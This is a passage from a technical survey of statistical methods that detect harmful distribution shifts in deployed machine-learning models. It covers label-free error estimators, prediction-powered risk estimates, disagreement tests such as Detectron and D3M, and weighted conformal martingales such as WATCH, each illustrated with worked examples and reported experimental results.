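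In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use an example of this kind to show that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under both covariate shift and label shift. They also consider an operator who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly, and prove that she can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if her assumptions about the shift allow only one distribution of labels given inputs.

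If the distribution of labels given inputs is known, it determines the accuracy. To prove the converse, suppose there are two classes and two possible worlds, A and B, that differ in how likely class 1 is at some inputs. A classifier answers "class 1" wherever class 1 is more likely in A than in B, and "class 0" everywhere else. It is more accurate in A, so no single estimate of its accuracy can be right in both worlds.

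Assumptions can therefore make the problem solvable. Under covariate shift, the operator can weight each source loss by how much more common its input has become, as long as the source data cover all the target inputs. Under label shift, she can estimate the new class shares from the inputs and weight each source loss by how much more common its class has become. But she can't learn from the inputs which assumption is true.

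Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate of the target error rate. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error rate, and their estimate is the share of target inputs below the same threshold. In the running example, this gives about 0.183 for both changes, which is too low for the label shift and too high for the covariate shift. In their experiments, the average estimation error was between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points on most benchmarks. It was roughly 7 to 18 points when the target contained subpopulations absent from the training data, which is too much for an operator with a tolerance of 5 points.

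### Late labels

If all labels arrive with the same lag, the tests that use labels still control false alarms, and the lag adds to the detection delay. A hospital that scores 50 patients a day and learns each outcome after 30 days makes 1,500 predictions between the start of a shift and the first label that could reveal it.

Label delays are more dangerous when they differ by outcome. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 loans. In the first year 100 of them default, but the others count as repaid only after three years. If the lender processes labels as they arrive, every label in the first year is a default, and the monitor soon raises a false alarm. The lender can avoid this by scoring every loan at the same age, for example by whether it defaulted within 12 months. The monitor then tracks only early defaults, but every loan contributes a label whatever its outcome.

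### Labels for a selected subset

Sometimes the model's output determines which labels arrive. Doctors may run a definitive test only on patients the model flags, and a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In the running example, suppose the operator gets true labels only for points the classifier assigns to class 1.

| Share of class 1 | Error rate on all points | Error rate on the labelled points |
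|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.087 | about 0.45 |
| 25% (source) | 0.127 | about 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.260 | about 0.03 |

As the share rises to 75%, the classifier makes twice as many errors overall, but its error rate on the labelled points falls to a seventh of its source value. A monitor that used only these labels would miss this harmful shift, and it would raise an alarm in cases where the classifier improved.

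If the operator chooses which predictions to label, she can avoid this problem by choosing at random. The labelled predictions are then a fair sample, and the tests work as before with fewer observations. She can also label some inputs more often than others and weight the losses to compensate. For example, she might label every point assigned to class 1 and a random tenth of the rest, and multiply the losses of that tenth by 10. The average weighted loss over all predictions, counting unlabelled ones as 0, then has the right expected value. But a single weighted loss can now be as large as 10, so the confidence bounds are wider. Weighting can't help with inputs that have no chance of receiving a label, such as the rejected loan applicants.

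### A second model that predicts errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the two-bound test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to streams with no labels at all. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled source data to predict the size of the first model's error from the input.
2. On further labelled source data, choose one threshold for the true error and another for the estimated error. The method flags an input if its estimated error exceeds the threshold. The researchers search a grid of threshold pairs, keep those for which fewer than 20% of flagged inputs have a low true error, and pick the pair that catches the most high errors.
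3. In deployment, track the share of inputs that the method flags.

The estimator's predictions can be inaccurate as long as most high-error inputs get higher estimates than most low-error ones. In the researchers' tests, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variance in the errors, but the flagged inputs accounted for 40% to 90% of the high errors.

A flagged input with a low true error is a false discovery. The share of high errors in deployment satisfies

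share of high errors = flagged share − false discoveries + missed high errors,

where each term is a share of all inputs. Missed errors can't be negative, so the share of high errors is at least the flagged share minus the false discoveries. The operator can't count false discoveries without labels, so Amoukou and colleagues assume that, on average up to any time, they are no more common than at the source. Then

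share of high errors ≥ flagged share − false discoveries at the source.

The operator can estimate both terms on the right, so she can run the two-bound test on the share of high errors instead of the average loss. If the assumption holds, the test has the same false-alarm guarantee as with true labels.

### A concept shift that breaks the assumption

Suppose a model predicts which patients will develop an infection. It doesn't account for the danger of one type of catheter, which 10% of patients have, and is wrong about 80% of them. It is wrong about 10% of everyone else, so its overall error rate is 17%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the limit is 22%. An error estimator has learned to flag exactly the patients with the catheter. The table compares three changes.

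| | Source | Manufacturer makes the catheter safe | Doctors use the old catheter more | New strain infects other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Error rate among flagged patients | 80% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate among other patients | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| False discoveries | 2% | 27% | 6% | 2% |
| Missed errors | 9% | 7% | 7% | 45% |
| True overall error rate | 17% | 10% | 31% | 53% |
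| Flagged share minus source false discoveries | 8% | 28% | 28% | 8% |

When the manufacturer makes the catheter safe, few of its users become infected. The model still predicts that they won't be, and it is now usually right. Doctors also start using the catheter for more patients, which triples the flagged share. The relation between inputs and labels has changed for the better, but the test measures only the flagged share, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. If doctors instead use the old catheter for more patients, the flagged share also triples, but the alarm is correct.

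The assumption also fails in this second case, since false discoveries rise from 2% to 6% simply because more patients are flagged. The lower bound of 28% is still below the true error rate of 31%, but only because the method misses enough errors to offset that rise.

With the new strain, the assumption holds, but the test raises no alarm even though the model is wrong about more than half of all patients. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed harm.

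### How well the error estimator worked

The test described above has low power because it compares the errors it catches with all errors at the source. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose another version, which counts only caught errors on both sides of the comparison, and use it in their main experiments. Its guarantee concerns only whether the share of caught errors has risen. That share can rise without any harm if the estimator catches more of the errors the model was already making.

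One experiment with four tabular datasets removed groups of records from the training data and gradually reintroduced them in deployment, which produced about 7,300 shifts. A shift counted as harmful if the same test, run with true labels and zero tolerance, raised an alarm. The label-free version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which puts estimated errors directly into the two-bound test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These percentages aren't strictly comparable because the two methods had different standards of harm, which gave about 3,000 harmful shifts for one and 1,200 for the other. The shifts mainly changed which inputs arrived, not how labels depend on them, so the experiment doesn't test the method against concept shift.

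Census data provided more natural shifts. The researchers trained a model for each US state and Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 2014. They then tested each model on the other places and on data up to 2018. Their test detected 48% of harmful shifts, while the simpler method detected 1%. Only 1.9% of their test's alarms were false.

The assumption about false discoveries held in only about half of the cases in these two experiments. Where it failed, the excess was often below 0.01. The researchers consider this small compared with their permitted false-alarm probability of 0.2, but it makes more sense to compare it with the tolerance, because the excess is an error in the estimated share of high errors. The excess would rarely matter with a tolerance of 0.05. With zero tolerance, it could cause a false alarm on a long stream, because the margin for the target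 keeps shrinking and only the margins for the source sample remain.

### Models that adapt during deployment

Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting a model to new inputs without using labels. TENT, for example, updates a model to make its predictions more confident. Adaptation can preserve accuracy for a while, but it can also ruin a model. In extreme cases, the model gives every input the same label.

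Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the label-free test to models that adapt at test time. They use the model's own uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its most likely class, instead of a trained error estimator, and flag inputs for which it is high. Since adaptation changes how confident the model is, they reset the threshold at every step by running the current model on 1,000 labelled source examples and choosing the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

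They also weaken the assumption, so that false discoveries may exceed their source level by up to the share of missed errors. In the catheter example, the weaker assumption allows the increase to 6% when doctors use the old catheter more, because 6% is less than 2% + 7%. It still rules out the increase to 27% when the catheter becomes safe.

For right-or-wrong losses, the accounting identity above shows that this assumption holds exactly when the flagged share minus the source false discoveries is no larger than the true running risk. So no weaker assumption could justify the bound, and checking the assumption is as hard as checking the bound itself. Schirmer and colleagues note that checking the assumption requires a labelled test stream. An operator with enough labels for that could estimate the risk directly.

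Losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, need an extra step to bound the risk. The risk is at least τ times the share of high losses, where τ is the threshold for a high loss. This step loosens the bound, so for these losses the researchers test whether high losses have become more common instead of whether the average loss has risen.

They tested the method with several kinds of adaptation, a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the error rate and a total error level of 0.20. Their test raised an alarm within 25 steps on photographs with severe noise, for every method in the main comparison, and it also detected a harmful shift in yearbook portraits. It raised no alarm on unshifted photographs, or on satellite images whose error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. In another experiment, they made TENT learn so fast that the model began assigning every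 image to one class, and the test detected the failure soon afterwards.

The assumption generally held after the first few steps. It failed throughout the stream for a model that didn't adapt and faced severe noise, a case in which the method keeps its threshold fixed. Uncertainty also worked badly for methods that adapt only the last layer of the network. The bound became so loose that the test missed severe shifts, so the researchers instead flagged inputs by their distance from the nearest class prototype. The stricter assumption of Amoukou and colleagues failed in nearly every realistic setting tested.

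### A few labels and many predictions

Labeling even a small random sample of predictions removes the need for such assumptions, but the test is slow with so few labels. In the running example, the two-bound test needs about 640 labels after the share of class 1 rises to 75%. An operator who makes 1,000 predictions a day and labels 1% of them would wait about 64 days.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses unlabelled inputs to make each true label more informative. A second model supplies synthetic labels for all inputs, and the true labels correct its mistakes. At each step, the estimated risk is

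η · (average synthetic loss on unlabelled inputs) + (average true loss on labelled inputs) − η · (average synthetic loss on labelled inputs).

The synthetic loss is the deployed model's loss measured against the synthetic label, and η ≥ 0 sets how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels.

For example, let η = 1 and suppose the deployed model disagrees with the synthetic labels on 8% of 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 inputs with true labels, it disagrees with the synthetic labels on 9% and with the true labels on 15%. The synthetic labels understate the error rate by 6 percentage points on the labelled inputs, so the estimate is 8% + 6% = 14%.

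The estimate is unbiased even if the synthetic labels are poor. Let R be the true risk at this step and s the expected synthetic loss. If the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, s is the same for both, so the expected value of the estimate is

ηs + R − ηs = R.

The operator has to choose η using only earlier steps, so that it can't depend on the losses it multiplies. She also has to choose the labelled inputs at random. If she labelled only those the model assigned to class 1, the two synthetic terms wouldn't cancel, and the average true loss would also be biased.

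Good synthetic labels reduce the variance of the estimate. Let n and N be the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs per step, and let ρ be the correlation between true and synthetic losses. With the best η, the variance is

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

times what it would be with the true labels alone. With 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, this factor is about 0.77 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.40 when ρ = 0.8.

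A deployed model can usefully supply its own synthetic labels when the loss is the Brier score, because that score also depends on the model's confidence. If the loss is just 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the labels aren't useful, because they always match the model's predictions and so every synthetic loss is 0.

The new estimate reduces variance, but it can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, while true losses lie between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the range is three times as wide, which increases the margin of the confidence sequence. Zhang and colleagues show that the alarm comes sooner only if the reduction in variance outweighs this effect.

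The method then runs the two-bound test with the new estimates. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α_S + α_T, whatever the quality of the synthetic labels.

### How much the synthetic labels helped

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, while monitoring with true labels alone raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method raised no alarm in the period tested, though the deployed model in this experiment didn't adapt.

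They also monitored a small language model answering questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and about 530 without them.

The synthetic labels therefore shortened the delay by about 20% on images and 12% on questions. With one true label per step, this saved about 40 true labels on images and 30 on questions, but the second model had to label thousands of inputs. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest second model and 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. When the researchers fixed η at 1 instead of adapting it, the alarm with the weakest model came at about step 528, so its synthetic labels brought almost no benefit.

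The total error level of 0.25 was also lenient, since it allows up to a quarter of healthy models to raise a false alarm at some point. A stricter level would have made both methods slower to raise an alarm.

### Tests based on disagreement

Another approach looks for inputs on which equally good models disagree. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) introduced Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the new inputs. Doing both is hard if the new inputs resemble the training data. The test raises an alarm if disagreement is much easier on the new inputs than on held-out source inputs.

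Disagreement shows that the training data don't determine how to classify the new inputs, but the deployed model may still classify them correctly. Amoukou and colleagues illustrate this with a perfect classifier whose inputs all move to one side. Another classifier can fit the training data equally well and give different answers for the new inputs, so the test raises a false alarm. Like an outlier score based on inputs, disagreement stays the same if the labels change but the inputs don't.

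Detectron needs the training data during deployment and has to train new classifiers for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid both requirements with a method called D3M:

1. Train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output.
2. Draw many batches from held-out source inputs. For each batch, sample several sets of predictions from the network and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's average prediction.
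3. In deployment, compute the same rate for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a high quantile of the source rates, such as the 90th percentile.

The comparison covered three harmful shifts. The heart-disease data and the Camelyon17 tissue images came from patients at different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows the share of runs in which each method detected the shift at an error level of 0.10.

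| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Both methods can detect some harmful shifts from 50 unlabelled inputs, far fewer than the hundreds of labels that a risk monitor typically needs. However, D3M's detection rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 on the heart-disease data with 50 inputs.

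Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018, and its performance hardly fell in later years. D3M rarely raised an alarm over this benign shift. When they instead trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients in deployment, its performance clearly fell, and all the methods they compared detected the change.

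Amoukou and colleagues report much worse results for Detectron on a health survey. It raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs on the first 100 inputs, before any shift had begun. With all 8,593 inputs, it detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false. A test with a fixed error level shouldn't raise so many alarms on unshifted data, so part of the problem may be how they applied Detectron.

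Like D-SOS, both disagreement tests are designed to be run once. Running D3M weekly at an error level of 0.05 would produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

### The methods compared

| Method | True labels in deployment | Main assumption | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bound test on labelled losses | all predictions or a random sample | whether a label arrives doesn't depend on the outcome | at most α, ever |
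| Prediction-powered estimate | at least one per step | labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution | at most α, ever |
| Error estimator with a threshold | none | false discoveries are no more common than at the source | at most α, ever, if the assumption holds |
| Model uncertainty with a threshold | none | any excess of false discoveries is no larger than the share of missed errors | at most α, ever, if the assumption holds |
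| Average thresholded confidence | none | the threshold that matches the source error rate also matches the target error rate | none |
| Detectron and D3M | none | models disagree more on new inputs only when the deployed model does worse | at most about α per batch if nothing has changed; for benign shifts, only under assumptions |

Only the two methods that use true labels can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

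## What can be said for exchangeability tests?

An exchangeability test on the inputs also can't detect such a concept shift, and one on the errors raises alarms over harmless changes. There are still four main arguments for keeping these tests, and each has a reply.

### They test the assumption behind conformal coverage

An exchangeability test warns the operator when the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction no longer applies.

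The test also checks every coverage level at once. Ties aside, a prediction set built for 10% miscoverage misses the true label exactly when that label's conformal p-value is at most 0.10, and likewise at any other level. Prinster and colleagues point out that if the miscoverage rate differs from its target at any level, the p-values can't be uniform.

For example, suppose the share of p-values below 0.01 rises from 1% to 4%, while the share between 0.01 and 0.10 falls from 9% to 6%. The 90% sets still miss 10% of labels, so a monitor of their miscoverage has no change to detect. But the 99% sets now miss four times as many labels as they should. A bettor who bets optimally on the p-values gains 0.031 in log wealth per label on average and raises an alarm after about 150 labels at α = 0.01.

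Coverage can hold even when exchangeability fails, as the bounds of Barber and colleagues show. A miscoverage monitor tests coverage directly, and an operator who cares about both 90% and 99% prediction sets can run one for each. The exchangeability test is more useful if she doesn't know in advance which levels will matter.

### They need no labels when they use only the inputs

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, argue that monitoring the inputs gives an early warning when labels are late or missing. The warning can prompt human review, more data collection or retraining.

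Their test gives each input a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and ranks it between 0 and 1 within a fixed source sample. The bettor stakes money on the average rank being above or below ½. Every bet carries a fee proportional to the source sample's margin of error, to allow for chance errors in that sample. With 1,000 source scores and 95% confidence, a standard margin is 0.043, so she can expect to profit only if the average rank differs from ½ by more than 0.043. The fee works like a small tolerance, but it depends on the sample size rather than on how much harm the user accepts.

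Liu and colleagues also restart the betting at every step, each time with a smaller share of the capital. In their experiments, when a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 unshifted inputs, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales did.

However, a faster alarm on the inputs doesn't show whether the model has become worse. It gives the operator a reason to collect labels, but it is weak evidence that the model needs retraining.

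### They require no choice of loss or tolerance

A model may serve users who disagree about which errors matter, and its developers may not know how it will fail. Developers must settle both questions before they can use a risk monitor, whereas an exchangeability test requires only a nonconformity score and an error level.

But the choice of score largely determines which shifts the test detects quickly, much as a loss determines which shifts count as harmful. In Vovk and colleagues' wine experiments, detection delays differed greatly between scores. The test also implicitly sets the tolerance at zero, which can make it useless on dependent data, where exchangeability can fail without any harmful shift.

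Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, show this for time-series forecasting. They ran a conformal martingale on the forecast errors of models that kept adapting to five public data streams. The martingale raised at least one alarm at α = 0.05 in all 135 runs without injected corruption. It used a sliding window and had no formal guarantee, but a standard martingale also raised an alarm in all 180 runs they replayed.

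Part of the cause was how they scored the forecasts. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, and the models issued a new one at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them. In a simulation where nothing changed and the scoring model was correct, this overlap raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Testing only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in that simulation. An operator can therefore avoid some useless alarms, but only by choosing carefully what to test.

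### They may warn before an average shows harm

An exchangeability test can raise an alarm while a decline is still within the tolerance, which gives the operator time to prepare in case the drift continues. In the running example, suppose the share of class 1 rises to 44% and the error rate reaches 0.177, exactly at the limit. With a large source sample and the right-or-wrong score, the best bet gains 0.010 per label, and the test raises an alarm after about 450 labels at α = 0.01.

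If the drift stops there, she gets the same alarm without any harmful shift. The early warning also comes from setting the tolerance to zero rather than from testing exchangeability. A betting test of the risk with its limit at 0.127 would use the same payoffs and gain the same 0.010 per label, but it would not raise an alarm if the model improved. She could therefore run two risk monitors, one with a low limit for warnings and one with a higher limit for action.

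The argument is stronger when labels arrive late. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared monitors for covariate shift (a change in the inputs) and concept shift (a change in how labels depend on the inputs). Concept shift took 1,300 observations to detect when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they were 1,000 observations late, and 3,300 when they were 2,000 late. The detection time for covariate shift stayed the same because that monitor used no labels.

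### How WATCH adapts to a mild shift

Prinster and colleagues try to keep the advantages of conformal martingales while avoiding alarms over benign covariate shift. Their system, WATCH, replaces the ordinary conformal p-value with a weighted one. The ordinary p-value gives every past example the same weight. The weighted p-value gives more weight to examples whose inputs have become more common:

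p = total weight of higher scores + θ · total weight of equal scores.

As before, θ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the equal scores include the new observation's own. The weight of an example with input x is proportional to the density ratio w(x), the density of x in deployment divided by its density at the source, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a source sample contains 500 younger and 500 older patients. A model makes a large error for 5% of the younger patients and 25% of the older ones, or 15% overall. In deployment, 80% of patients are younger, so the rate of large errors falls to 9%. A martingale based on ordinary p-values can grow as a result of this improvement.

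The density ratio is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 for younger patients and 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 for older ones. The source sample contains 25 large errors among younger patients and 125 among older ones. After weighting, they count as 25 · 1.6 + 125 · 0.4 = 90 out of 1,000. This matches the 9% seen in deployment, so the bettor cannot expect to profit.

In practice, nobody knows the density ratio. WATCH estimates it by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from recent ones and updating it as more inputs arrive. If the training data has equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds that an input is recent estimate the ratio. In the example, a perfect classifier would give odds of 1.6 to 1 that a younger patient is recent.

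Weighting works only if the source data cover the new inputs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* also states this condition. If the new patients are much older than any in the source sample, we cannot use the source examples to estimate how large the model's errors will be for them.

If a new observation has at least 10% of the total weight, a 90% prediction set has to include every possible label, so it gives no information. WATCH treats this as a reason for an alarm and sets θ to 0, which lowers the p-value and makes an alarm come sooner.

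### A second martingale on the inputs

WATCH also runs a standard conformal martingale on the inputs alone, using the distance to the nearest neighbour as the score. All weights are equal at first. When the input martingale passes a preset threshold, WATCH starts estimating density ratios and stops adding new observations to the reference sample.

The two martingales together help to identify the cause of an alarm, as in the authors' sepsis example.

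| Change | Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, who are common in the training data | detects a change | no alarm | mild covariate shift |
| Patients much older than any in the training data | detects a change | alarm | extreme covariate shift |
| A new strain that is severe in children, with the same mix of patients | no change detected | alarm | concept shift |

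The diagnosis can be wrong if two changes happen together. If the new strain also brought more children to the hospital, both martingales could raise an alarm, and WATCH would diagnose an extreme covariate shift. An engineer might then collect data on unusual patients and overlook the new strain.

### The missing assumption in the theorem

The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed that correctly weighted p-values are independent for any joint distribution of the data. Version 5 corrects this; the gap was found during a review of the theory that used an AI model, Claude Opus 5. The theorem also needs an assumption called bag sufficiency, which means that once we know the "bag" of past values (the values without their order), their order gives no further information about the next observation.

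Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they are equal, the third is another fair toss, and if they differ, the third always equals the second. The sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 have the same bag but lead to different third values, so bag sufficiency fails.

Each weighted p-value is still uniform on its own. But a second p-value below ½ makes the order 0, 1 more likely than 1, 0, and so makes a small third p-value more likely. The third p-value then averages 5/12 instead of ½. A bettor who multiplies her wealth by 3/2 − p in this case, and doesn't bet otherwise, gains 1/12 of her wealth on average whenever she bets. Her wealth is no longer a test martingale, so Ville's inequality doesn't limit false alarms.

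The stream with clustered misses also violates bag sufficiency, because the chance of a miss depends on the latest outcome. WATCH tests a hypothesis that assumes independent observations, which always satisfy bag sufficiency. Prinster and colleagues therefore say the correction doesn't affect their practical claims or experiments.

The guarantee also has a gap after adaptation starts, because all later p-values share the chance errors of one fixed reference sample. Drawing a new reference sample for every observation restores the guarantee, as does assuming that the sample is large enough to match the source distribution exactly. An operator with a modest sample has only an approximate guarantee.

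### Does WATCH avoid benign alarms?

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tabular datasets, with neural networks that predicted a number and conformal intervals with a target coverage of 90%. In the medical-expenditure data, they shifted the sample towards younger, more educated people after 500 of 3,000 test records. Coverage of the ordinary intervals rose, but the standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH made its intervals narrower, kept the target coverage and raised no alarm on average over 200 runs. The standard martingale's alarm was for an improvement, like the one we calculated for the running example, but here the records were real and the shift was simulated.

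They also brightened some of the photographs in CIFAR-10. When more than half were left unchanged and the rest had the mildest brightening, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When only 30% were left unchanged and the rest had the strongest brightening, WATCH raised an alarm.

Under mild corruption of CIFAR-10, WATCH raised an average of 12.2 unnecessary alarms across all corruption types, compared with 34.3 for the standard martingale. On handwritten digits, the averages were 7.3 and 25.4. Weighting removed about two thirds of the unnecessary alarms, but many remained.

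The result also depends on the density-ratio estimate. In a synthetic example, a logistic regression could not separate old inputs from new ones, and WATCH raised an alarm even though coverage had risen sharply. A neural network estimated the ratio well enough to avoid the alarm.

### Are risk monitors slower?

The WATCH paper also compares its method with the betting test of Podkopaev and Ramdas on simulated concept shifts that began 100 observations after deployment. The risk test monitored miscoverage with zero tolerance. The table gives the average detection delay, in observations, over 200 runs with weighted prediction sets.

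| Data | WATCH, false alarm probability at most 1% | Risk test, same guarantee | WATCH with restarts | Risk test with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

In the last two columns, the guarantee is an average of at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm.

WATCH was three to five times faster under the stricter guarantee. Prinster and colleagues say that it was also significantly faster with restarts, but the table clearly supports this only for superconductors, since the two delays were practically the same for bike sharing. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH throughout. We should expect this when the inputs haven't changed, because WATCH then doesn't need to change its weights.

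Much of the advantage comes from what each test measures. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed and their spread grows by 30%, so that miscoverage of the 90% sets rises to about 21%. For α = 0.01, we can compare three bettors who know the best bet:

- **Bets on the size of every error:** about 56 labels to an alarm.
- **Bets only on whether the set misses, with a limit of exactly 10%:** about 94 labels.
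- **Same bet, with the limit estimated from 1,000 source labels and half the error budget:** about 210 labels.

The martingale therefore benefits from using the size of each error, while the miscoverage monitor records only whether each prediction set missed the outcome. A risk test could recover some of this information by monitoring the absolute error, capped at a fixed maximum. The rest of the difference in this example comes from the margin and error budget needed to estimate the source risk.

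The claim that WATCH is data-efficient is fair when prediction sets already need a calibration sample. WATCH reuses that sample, while the risk test needs a second one to bound the source miscoverage, though a risk test with a fixed limit needs no source sample.

The comparison covers only harmful shifts, and how fast each alarm detects those isn't enough to judge which is better overall. An operator who sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points deliberately accepts a longer wait in exchange for fewer alarms about small changes.

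Oda reimplemented WATCH and found that it detected sharp rule changes within 34 to 51 observations, much faster than his own method. But it missed three of five subtler concept shifts and raised false alarms on two of five unshifted test streams at every threshold up to 10,000. He blames unstable density-ratio weights. The sample is small, and he designed the comparison around a competing method, so the results are a reason to test WATCH on local data but don't give a general estimate of its reliability.

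### An explained shift can still be harmful

A weighted martingale tests the hypothesis that a change in the inputs, as estimated by the density ratio, explains the data. This hypothesis neither implies nor follows from the one a risk monitor tests, which is that the risk is within its limit.

Suppose the inputs stay the same, but a change in the labels makes the model more accurate. The weights stay equal, so WATCH behaves like a standard martingale and can raise an alarm over the improvement, as in the earlier calculation. It would correctly diagnose concept shift, but the shift would be benign.

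The opposite mistake, missing a harmful shift, is more serious. In the example with younger and older patients, suppose the share of older patients rises from 50% to 90%. The rate of large errors then rises from 15% to 23%. If a large error counts as harm and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the shift is harmful. But the weighted source sample gives the same 23% rate, so the weighted martingale is unlikely to raise an alarm. WATCH can widen the prediction sets to preserve coverage, but the model's point predictions are still worse than the user accepts.

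Some concept shifts also leave the scores unchanged. If a model once overestimated a patient's blood pressure by 5 points and now underestimates it by 5, its absolute error is the same. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) states this limitation for a related one-off test, which compares weighted source scores with scores from a small labelled target sample. A rejection shows that the density ratio is wrong or that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, but either can also be true when the test does not reject.

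### Using the evidence to adapt the model

A martingale can also guide changes to the model without waiting for an alarm. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, monitor the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier is uncertain. The method, called POEM, needs no labels in deployment:

1. Convert the entropy of each new prediction into its rank u among source entropies, between 0 and 1.
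2. Multiply wealth by 1 + b(u − ½), where b is a stake learned from past ranks. A positive b is a bet that the classifier has become less certain.
3. Use the same bet to calculate an adjusted rank, bu²/2 + (1 − b/2)u, and find the source entropy with that rank.
4. Update the network's normalization layers to move its entropy towards that value.

For example, if b = 1 and u = 0.80, the adjusted rank is 0.72, so the update makes the classifier slightly more certain. Without evidence of a shift, b stays near 0 and the model hardly changes.

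On ImageNet photographs with the most severe corruption, POEM raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, while the best competing method reached 64.14%. For a ResNet, POEM's lead was only 0.27 percentage points.

Matching source entropies doesn't ensure that the predictions are right. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the mix of classes could trigger unnecessary adaptation. Such a change would alter the entropies even if the classifier still handled each class as well as before.

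Adaptation can also remove the evidence a monitor needs to detect a shift. In the forecasting experiments of Han and colleagues, the adapting model adjusted to a sustained change within one forecast horizon, while the original, frozen model's errors stayed high. An operator has to monitor the adapted model to know whether users are receiving bad predictions, but if she also wants to know whether the world has changed, she should keep a frozen copy and monitor that too.

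### Running both alarms

An operator can run both alarms if each triggers a different response. An exchangeability alarm prompts someone to inspect the data or collect more labels, and a risk alarm prompts an intervention, such as retraining the model or taking it out of use.

Oda gives some evidence for responding differently to covariate shift and concept shift. In his simulated covariate shift, retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. After one type of concept shift, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%.

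The exchangeability alarm is most useful when it helps the operator decide where to use a limited labelling budget. Suppose the model in the running example makes 1,000 predictions a day, and she normally labels a random 1% of them. The share of class 1 then rises from 25% to 75%. With the best stake, the betting test of the risk needs about 380 labels, or 38 days.

The share of inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1 rises immediately from 21% to 52%. A bettor who knew this could detect the change from about 20 unlabelled inputs at α = 0.01. If the operator responds to the alarm by labelling 20% of predictions, the risk test gets its 380 labels in about two days.

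She should still label a random 1% of predictions when there is no alarm, because a concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged. If she picks the predictions to label at random and sets the labelling rate before seeing the outcomes, the betting test still controls false alarms under the conditional-risk hypothesis. An unweighted average of the labelled losses would no longer estimate the running risk, because it would overweight the period after the first alarm.

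A single limit on the probability of a false alarm can be divided between the two tests. If the exchangeability test has a false-alarm probability of at most 1% and the risk test has at most 5%, then by the union bound, the probability that either ever raises a false alarm on an unchanged stream is at most 6%. After a benign shift, an exchangeability alarm is correct, but the probability that the risk test leads to an unnecessary intervention is still at most 5%.

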